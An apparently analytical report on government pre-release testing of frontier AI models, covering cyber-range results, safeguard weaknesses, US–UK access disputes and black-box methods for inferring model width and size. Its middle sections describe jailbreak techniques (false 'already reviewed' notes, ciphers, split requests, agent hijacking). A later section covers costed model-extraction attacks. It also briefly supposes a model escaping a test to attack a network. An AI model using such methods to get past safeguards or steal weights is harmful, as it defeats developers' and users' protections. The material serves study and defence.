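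An outsider could not easily have repeated the test by buying access to the model, because UK AISI ran it with cyber safeguards disabled and customers get a version with them on. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Skilled attackers might get past the safeguards more often. A version without safeguards probably gives a tester a larger advantage for long autonomous attacks than for single questions, because keeping a model on a forbidden task for 15 hours while the company monitors the account is much harder than getting one forbidden answer out of it.

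UK AISI says that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier ranges. The runs also gave the institute records of 23 successful attacks on a well-configured Windows network, and some may contain techniques that security specialists don't know. A government could use these records for defence or attack, though they would lose value as software makers fix the weaknesses or other people's models find the same methods. UK AISI has not said what it does with the records or whether any technique was new to the NCSC.

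Because of this finding, the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also said that none of the advice was new, only more urgent. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, the test was valuable to the extent that it made organisations act sooner on advice they already had.

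These results don't show how OpenAI built the models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, so OpenAI must have changed something, perhaps by training more on long tasks or making the model larger, but the scores don't show what. A rival developer can learn from them that the improvement is possible, which may be useful, but not how to achieve it.

### Weaknesses in safeguards

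UK and US testers have also found ways past the safeguards that companies put around their models. They had unusually generous access for this work, and their findings were unusually sensitive, because anyone who knows a working method of defeating the safeguards can use the model in ways other customers cannot.

The best-documented American case involves ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's account of its work with the two institutes, early access helped CAISI understand the system before attacking the released product. CAISI found two flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. Conventional security measures would have blocked attacks that used the flaws alone, but the combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate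 the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic's post on the same kind of collaboration describes weaknesses in Claude's classifiers. Testers got past early versions by inserting false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the request. Others hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak, a method that works on many requests, led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

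An outsider might have found some of these weaknesses with an ordinary account. The ChatGPT Agent attack worked on a product that anyone with a subscription could use, and independent researchers regularly publish jailbreaks. Special access mainly made the search faster. A tester who can compare the model with and without its safeguards can tell at once whether a request failed because a filter blocked it or because the model couldn't do it. With live classifier scores, the tester can also see whether a new wording is getting closer to success.

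The companies repaired these flaws before the public learned about them, so readers could not exploit them. The testers knew about the flaws earlier and could have withheld some for their own use. I know of no evidence that either institute did so, but a company can't easily rule it out, because a report doesn't show whether the testers left a flaw out. The company can partly protect itself by replacing its safeguards, which may stop a withheld flaw from working without the tester knowing why.

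### Chinese models, tested without consent

Assessments of Chinese models by CAISI, the American centre, differ from the usual arrangement between tester and developer. Most of these models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without the developer's consent, and the developer learns the results when the public does.

In an assessment published in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models performed better, especially in software engineering and hacking. The largest differences were in security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

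CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Critics such as Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected that the centre had found no backdoor or hidden data collection, and that it presented ordinary features of open models as threats. The second objection is partly right, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. A jailbreak score is therefore better evidence about the default product than about what a determined attacker could do, though it still matters to a company that installs the model unchanged. CAISI's stated interest in international AI competition is also a reason to check its comparisons against those of other evaluators.

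The Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and cyber ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. UK AISI separately found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. The two institutes are partners and share some tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators would be. It still suggests that CAISI was not underrating a Chinese model to please its own government.

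CAISI reached a mixed verdict on GLM-5.2's safeguards. The safeguards allowed the model to help develop working cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models' safeguards did. But CAISI found that the model may be more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closer than GLM-5.2 to the most cyber-capable American models. When CAISI tested it on the British cyber range "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

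These tests needed no special access to the models, and a laboratory in any country with a comparable range could run similar ones. The weights show a model's architecture but don't include a record of the training data or methods used to produce them. CAISI's published findings, like the British ones, describe what the models do and how well their safeguards work.

### How long a capability stays exclusive

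A finding about a closed model can give its tester an advantage only until open-weight models match it, even if the company never sells the model and the tester never publishes the finding.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The institute had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. For the new estimate, it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on 70 narrow tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also compared them on its cyber ranges, including ten runs by each model on "The Last Ones". It ran the Chinese models through other companies' servers, so the developers did not see the tests.

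On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in hacking even when it came out. The best open model was therefore 4 to 7 months behind, and DeepSeek was further behind on long attacks. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

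The estimated lag may be slightly too long, because UK AISI did not tune its methods to the open models and so probably understated their capabilities. It may also be too short for the newest systems, since the institute warns that it can't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In December the NCSC's Haigh cited a similar lag of 4 to 6 months and expected open models to reach Astra's level during 2027.

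Applying the July estimate to the models described above gives rough dates:

| Closed model | First appeared | Could a customer repeat the British test? | Open-weight equivalent, if the lag holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No, Anthropic did not sell it | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Only by getting past the safeguards | January to April 2027 |
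| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Only by getting past the safeguards | March to June 2027 |

Kimi K3 offers an early check on the first row. Its developer had promised the weights for the end of July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on "The Last Ones", compared with three for Mythos Preview, and averaged 17 steps, compared with 22. Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, had averaged 16. The averages suggest a lag of nearly six months, which is within the British estimate, but the single success shows that open models had begun to do occasionally what none of them could do in April.

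Most governments must wait until the lag ends to examine a capability without anyone's permission. China's position is different because its own companies build the leading open models and have them before they publish the weights. A Chinese institute could learn what such a model can do earlier than these dates suggest if the developer cooperates.

UK AISI estimated this lag only for cyber skills. The lag also doesn't apply to knowledge about a particular product. An open model that matches GPT-6 Astra at hacking won't show how to defeat OpenAI's classifiers or how often Astra attacks targets that nobody assigned to it. That knowledge stays exclusive until someone publishes it, and it is useful only until OpenAI changes the model or its safeguards.

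## Government decisions to grant or withhold access

How hard governments compete for early access to a model roughly indicates what they expect to gain from it. In 2026 the American government cut off foreigners' access to two models, asked developers to give its own reviewers access first, and then let British testers back in. Officials explained little of this publicly, and several of the most important claims come from unnamed sources in news reports.

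### The export directive of 12 June

In early June President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the order's main provision would give the US government access to the most capable models before any of the developer's other partners. A classified threshold would determine which models are covered. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, an article from later that month, adds that developers would share these models 30 days before a broader release. The order describes the process as voluntary.

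On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Glasswing had just grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* describes Mythos 5 as the unrestricted version.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. American export rules allow this because they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check each customer's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. As written, the order also covered the British testers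 who had attacked Fable's safeguards at Anthropic's invitation in the previous weeks.

Lutnick's letter did not say what the danger was. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

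Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026), which relays a story by the news site Semafor, reports that the administration acted partly because it feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The directive did not mention this.

In the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article called it the first such request before a launch. OpenAI executives said in a briefing that the voluntary process in the executive order did not exist yet.

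The controls on Anthropic ended in two stages. In late June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), citing a letter seen by Bloomberg. He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

### British testers lose access and regain it

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The Financial Times broke the story, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access.

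The reason is less clear. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic gave the British no explanation.

On 24 September Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American reviewers had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An unnamed senior official in Washington told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the government had done the same with "every new frontier model". Anthropic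 and OpenAI declined to comment.

The reported dates are hard to reconcile. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had done so more than three weeks before Politico's story. Both can be true if officials made the request long before journalists heard of it. But the Cabinet Office told IT Pro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. Either the policy was newer than the senior official claimed, or it let the British test a model once the Americans had finished. In the second case, the institute could still miss its chance to test before launch, because testers often get only a few days and American reviewers could use them all.

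The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request. The change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan confirmed the change in a speech the next day. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

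Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. It lasted 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. The best evidence that access resumed is that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before OpenAI launched it. Narayan suggested that a country that depends on another's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

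The EU AI Office has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in June, while the export controls were in force, but the meeting did not address the controls.

The European Commission has since proposed measures to build up Europe's own AI infrastructure, and a group of British companies that includes BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. These plans are mostly about being able to use AI. They show how much the June cut-off worried governments, but give little evidence of how much a government expects to learn from a test.

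### Explanations for the restrictions

Fear that a model would reach China explains the June export controls better than the September request to delay British testing. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls. Diversion means that a product ends up with a person or country the seller did not intend, which fits Semafor's story about a China-linked group. The September request only delayed British testing, so a leak from the British institute would still have been possible after the American review. The delay would have made such a leak less harmful, though, if American organisations had used the time to repair their systems.

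The American review also leaves out open-weight models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Anyone anywhere can download these models as soon as they are released, so leaving them out would be strange if officials mainly feared foreign access. It makes more sense if officials assume that open models will stay several months behind closed ones.

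The wish for a first look has the most support. The senior official described it to Politico, and the executive order includes the same request. Axios reported that the Commerce Department had already extended its testing agreements to more companies in May and renegotiated the older ones. CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that the administration now approves the lists of organisations that get early access from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House calls participation voluntary.

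British officials suspected commercial motives, telling the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But Anthropic lost customers all over the world because of the June order, and UK AISI does skilled security work for developers for free, so a company would lose by excluding it for competitive reasons. RUSI suggests a subtler commercial motive. Government contracts are lucrative, so a company may value Washington's trust more than its relationship with a foreign tester. This would explain why Anthropic went along with the White House's request, but not why the White House made it.

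Bargaining probably mattered in June. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the US government, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. IT Pro adds that Anthropic offered the government expanded early access. Officials ended up with more of the access that the executive order had called voluntary, but that does not prove they issued the directive to get it. Bargaining is also a weaker explanation for October, when Narayan mentioned conversations with the Americans but no concessions to them.

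Britain lobbied partly to recover diplomatic standing, so its lobbying is not purely a measure of what its testers learn. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI standards and to make them the main subject of its G20 presidency. He would find that harder if the country's own institute could not examine the leading models.

### Would early access help a rival?

The September dispute was between allies, and access for a rival is a harder case. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists China among the countries that now have a national AI safety institute. Suppose that institute got the best access UK AISI gets: some days with an unreleased model, a helpful-only version, and conversations with the developer's own evaluators, but no weights.

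The clearest benefit to China would be time to prepare. The US government asked for 30 days because it believes that a month's notice lets defenders do something useful, and notice would help Chinese defenders in the same way. A Chinese institute could test the model on copies of Chinese ministries' networks, which no published evaluation covers, and then repair the weak points. Those repairs would reduce any advantage that American agencies hoped to gain by using the model for hacking, though they would not hurt the United States directly.

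A tester could also use its time with the model to find flaws to attack. Two British government pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in the government's own systems, according to Narayan. A tester could use the same method on systems it does not own and not report the flaws. A rival's institute could run the model on widely used software while claiming to evaluate it, give the results to its intelligence service, and keep them after the test ended.

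Keeping the test short would not prevent this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, $100,000 pays for nearly 600 runs, and the tester can run them side by side over one weekend. Searching real software would have different costs, but the same is true of any task that a model can do many times at once. A limit on the number of queries would constrain a rival much more than a limit on days.

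The helpful-only version matters more here than it does for an ally. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public and reserves Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, which suggests the company sees most of the danger in the version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A foreign military hacker with an ordinary account would therefore face refusals that a tester with the helpful-only version would not.

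Knowledge of how capable a model is would be worth less to a rival, because so much of it is public. Developers publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks, and UK AISI released its findings on the first Mythos model within a week. A rival could find out that a new model was dangerous without running its own tests, which would mainly teach it about its own networks.

Knowledge of elicitation might stay useful longest. If a developer's staff explained which prompts and tools get the best performance from a model, a Chinese institute could pass the advice to Chinese companies, which could use it on their own models long after the test. It is hard to say how much they would gain, since at least one Chinese group evidently knew a lot about elicitation already. RUSI stresses that tools and operator skill already account for a good deal of what attackers achieve with AI, and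 cites a case that Anthropic disclosed. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with software the group had built around it, to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

That case is also the best argument against the value of early access. The attackers used a product already on the market, so they didn't need a private agreement. Once a model is on sale, a rival that tested it early has only the lead it gained in the days before release.

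Early access to a model would add more for a rival government than for an ally, because the rival's alternatives are worse. A British ministry can lawfully buy access to a model once it is released, but a Chinese one generally can't. Anthropic excludes China and has extended its ban to companies elsewhere whose ownership exposes them to Chinese control, according to Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. Determined users get round such bans, and American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing so to train their own models. But accounts that break the rules are less reliable than legitimate ones, and the developer may close them at any moment.

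A rival given access without the weights would lose the model when the test ended. It could not build the model into its weapons or hacking tools, or retrain it in private. The developer could also limit and monitor the rival's queries. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A Chinese institute might not want to reveal its questions, however. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai says many in China worry about American AI companies passing customer data to the US government or military (The Business Times, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*).

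A rival may also have easier ways to get what it wants. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that the leading companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a rival that can steal the weights gains little from a supervised test, except perhaps help with the theft.

How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon the rival can build something equivalent, and American estimates of that have varied. In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American lead over China at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. By May, Highload says, some officials and industry figures thought that it had grown to nine months or even a year. With those estimates, the gain for a rival looks roughly like this:

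| How the developer releases the model | When a rival could have a similar capability anyway | What testing before release would add |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | On release day | Some days' or weeks' notice |
| General sale, with safeguards | On release day, but with refusals and through accounts that break the rules | Notice, and use without refusals while the test lasts |
| Vetted partners only | When its own models catch up, in perhaps three months to a year | Use of an ability that it otherwise lacks, while the test lasts |

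Pre-release access would give a rival a meaningful advantage in the last case, and some advantage in the second if the tester got a helpful-only version and a large number of queries. The advantage would be small if the model were about to go on sale anyway and the tester got a modest number of queries with safeguards on. In every case the rival gains more from using the model than from knowing about it, so sharing only test scores would be much safer.

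An ally with the same access is less dangerous mainly because of its interests and its relationship with the United States. UK AISI reports the flaws it finds to the company that can fix them, and Britain wants American software to be secure because it relies on that software. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. If Britain leaked information or misused a finding, it could lose far more than one round of tests. China has no such partnership to lose, so its testers would have only the prospect of future access to keep them honest, which is a weaker incentive if the current model is valuable enough.

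### Beijing's request and the US–China dialogue

There is no public record of an American developer giving a Chinese state body access to a model before release. Anthropic has refused at least one informal request. At a meeting in Singapore that the Carnegie Endowment organised in the spring of 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's delegates to give Beijing access to Mythos. The request was not an official one from the Chinese government, but think tanks often sound out positions before diplomats do. According to Highload, the White House's National Security Council reacted with concern, and some officials saw the request as further proof that Beijing would use any channel to get American models.

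In August, The Business Times carried a report, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials in Beijing feared Mythos as an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China the model for normal purposes. The officials' complaint has some force, because a country that can't examine a model has to prepare for the worst its rival might do with it. A defensive test could show that some of those preparations were unnecessary.

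There is no public record of American testers getting early access to Chinese models either. They have examined those models mostly after the developers published the weights. An exchange would also favor China. Early access to an open Chinese model would give the American government a few weeks' notice of abilities that the best American models probably already had, while China would see models ahead of its own. Beijing also guards its AI companies. It blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus and told Chinese firms they need official approval to take American investment.

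After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also includes a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

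Bessent gave more detail in November. He said either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents, and he expected the two to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, but Bessent was speaking at a public National Committee on US-China Relations event. He did not mention giving either side access to the other's models.

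This is close to sharing protocols, which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues rated as less risky than sharing evaluations. The risk depends largely on what counts as a best practice. Advice on isolating a model during a test, or on recording the results, would help both countries avoid accidents. Advice on elicitation would also help whichever country was behind catch up.

Using the warning channel could also reveal information about unreleased models. If one built by an American company broke out of a test and attacked a foreign network, promptly warning Beijing would disclose that the model existed and roughly what it could do. Both governments would have to decide, probably within hours, how much to say. Each may be tempted to wait until the incident is public, when the warning would be least useful.

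Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a looser version, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement was not in any written statement. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

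Warnings may be the easiest thing to share. Bradley told CEPA that he could imagine China receiving safety warnings about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A government that had tested such a model could warn China without giving it access.

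## Experiments on inferring a model's design from its outputs

Since 2024, researchers have tested how much a model's answers reveal about how its developer built it. They have exactly measured one basic dimension of several commercial models, roughly estimated total size, and learned little about training. None of these experiments took place inside a government evaluation, so applying the results to foreign testers requires some inference.

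### Counting a model's dimensions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it first computes a hidden state h, a list of d numbers. Its final layer then turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here z holds the V scores, one per token, and W is a table of weights with V rows and d columns, where d is the hidden dimension, or width. V can be about 100,000 while d is a few thousand, so the final layer turns a short list of numbers into a much longer one. Whatever the prompts, the long lists can vary in only d independent ways.

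The following toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2. Its hidden states for three prompts are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 1).

| Token | Weights in W | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Scores, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| D | −1, 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| E | −1, −2 | −3 | 1 | −5 |

An outsider sees only the last three columns. The third column of scores is exactly twice the first plus the second, and the scores for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of the first two, so the outsider can conclude that d is 2 without seeing W or any hidden state.

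If Q is the table of scores from n prompts and H is the table of hidden states behind them, then Q = WH. The rank of Q, meaning the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others, can't exceed d. If the columns of W are independent, the rank equals d once the prompts are varied enough.

Real services return log-probabilities instead of raw scores. Each log-probability is the score minus a constant that is the same for every token, so subtracting the average removes the constant. Rounding errors also prevent any column from being a perfect mixture of the others, so researchers measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction and look for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of significant directions rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's true width.

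An outsider can recover the final layer, W, from the outputs only up to an unknown transformation, because replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h, for any invertible d × d table G, gives exactly the same scores.

### Commercial models and the providers' response

Two groups published this method at about the same time. One of them, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), tested it on five OpenAI models with the company's permission in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI's service showed only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used this setting to reconstruct the full list of scores. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they calculated for all five models were exactly right.

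| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta measured the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. They got a figure between 4,600 and 4,650, but guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the measurement up. From this they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters (weights) for each token. It could have many more in total if it was a mixture-of-experts model,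 which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might keep the feature, since the pattern of outputs also works as a signature. Customers could use it to notice when a company changes a model without telling them, and a tester could check that the model on sale is the one it tested. Carlini and colleagues instead proposed defences, including padding the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is. Google and OpenAI changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

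Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most providers now show at most the probability of the token the model actually produced, and no longer let customers adjust the scores. With some funding from the US government, they tested whether these restrictions were enough. Their method collects these single probabilities over a huge number of answers until it has scores for the same tokens across many prompts, then counts independent directions as before. It also times how long a model takes to start answering long prompts, which gives a clue to how many layers the model has.

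On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and total size were off by about half, even when the researchers supplied the correct width. The method used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, typically about 400 billion per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. To finish in one week, a tester would have to process about 660,000 tokens a second, which the host would surely notice.

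Ellis and colleagues tested no commercial models, and their largest model had 30 billion parameters. The timing estimates also depend on comparing the target with known models on similar equipment, which a tester using a host's private servers may not be able to do. The width can therefore still be measured in principle, but the restrictions have made it harder to measure and the result less certain.

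### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Other methods need only the text a model writes. Their premise is that a model must store facts and passages in its parameters, so one that remembers more is probably larger.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,311 factual questions, ranging from well-known to very obscure. Among 93 open models of known size, scores rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models reason much better than older ones of the same size but knew no more facts, which supports using factual knowledge to estimate size. The estimates are uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction. After an outside check found that an earlier version's scoring did not match its description, Li changed the scoring and began reporting ranges.

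Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested how well models could continue passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and used the results to infer only a minimum size for each model. The minimum was correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the study, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of their true size.

| Model | Minimum size in Nikolić's test | Li's estimate (90% range) |
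|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion (0.7–6.9 trillion) |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4 trillion) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1 trillion) |

The two sets of figures are compatible, since every minimum is below the matching range, but they suggest different rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 has by far the highest minimum, while GPT-4.1 has the highest estimate. Refusals also distort the results. Li's estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer model declining more questions. A helpful-only version might not solve this, because these refusals seem to come from caution about uncertain facts, not from rules against harmful requests.

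A model's size matters to a rival because, as Nikolić points out, without it nobody can tell whether a better model reflects a better method, better data or simply more parameters. The British cyber results raised this question about GPT-6 Astra. With the current methods, an outsider would probably notice if OpenAI had made it ten times larger than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not if it had made it 50% larger. These methods work with an ordinary account, and Nikolić's needed only a few million tokens per model, so an official tester would gain little beyond getting the answer earlier.

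### Lineage and training data

Shared mistakes can also indicate that two models are related. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to obscure questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions both got wrong, which suggests they share most of their weights. For models from different companies, the typical figure was zero.

By this test, Claude Opus 4.1 was an update of Opus 4, which matches Anthropic's own description, while GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 appeared to come from new training runs. A competitor would learn from that how often OpenAI has the resources to train a model from scratch. But many of the comparisons rest on only a few dozen shared errors, and no outsider can check the conclusions about closed models. GPT-5 and Grok-4, from different companies, shared 38% of their errors on 21 questions, and Li does not rule out an innocent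 explanation for the overlap.

Researchers can also estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data, because models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) presents a method that uses only a model's written answers and works on commercial models. In several settings it did better than methods that use token scores.

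This could help a tester find out whether a model has already seen the test questions. It is much less useful for copying a developer's data, because the outsider must already have the text to ask about it. These results would not let anyone reconstruct a private dataset or learn how the developer filtered and mixed its sources.

There is also a mathematical limit on what outputs can reveal about design. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) reports that any model whose scores have rank d behaves exactly like a much simpler kind of network with the same width. Two different designs can therefore produce identical outputs, so no number of questions would tell them apart.

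### What each kind of access reveals

A tester can learn more than the model's width from log-probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a tester with the full list of them can recover the model's final hidden state up to a linear transformation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that even the top 20 scores carry information about parts of an input that the question did not ask about. But this information concerns how the model processed one input, and it reveals little about how the developer trained the model.

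The table leaves out exposed reasoning and distillation, which could reveal or transfer more.

| Access | Capability | Architecture | Training data | Training procedure | What an evaluation adds to a customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Most of it, depending on elicitation and safeguards | Total size, within about a factor of three | Whether the model has probably seen a text the tester already has | Whether a release is probably an update or a new training run | Days or weeks of notice, and sometimes a helpful-only version |
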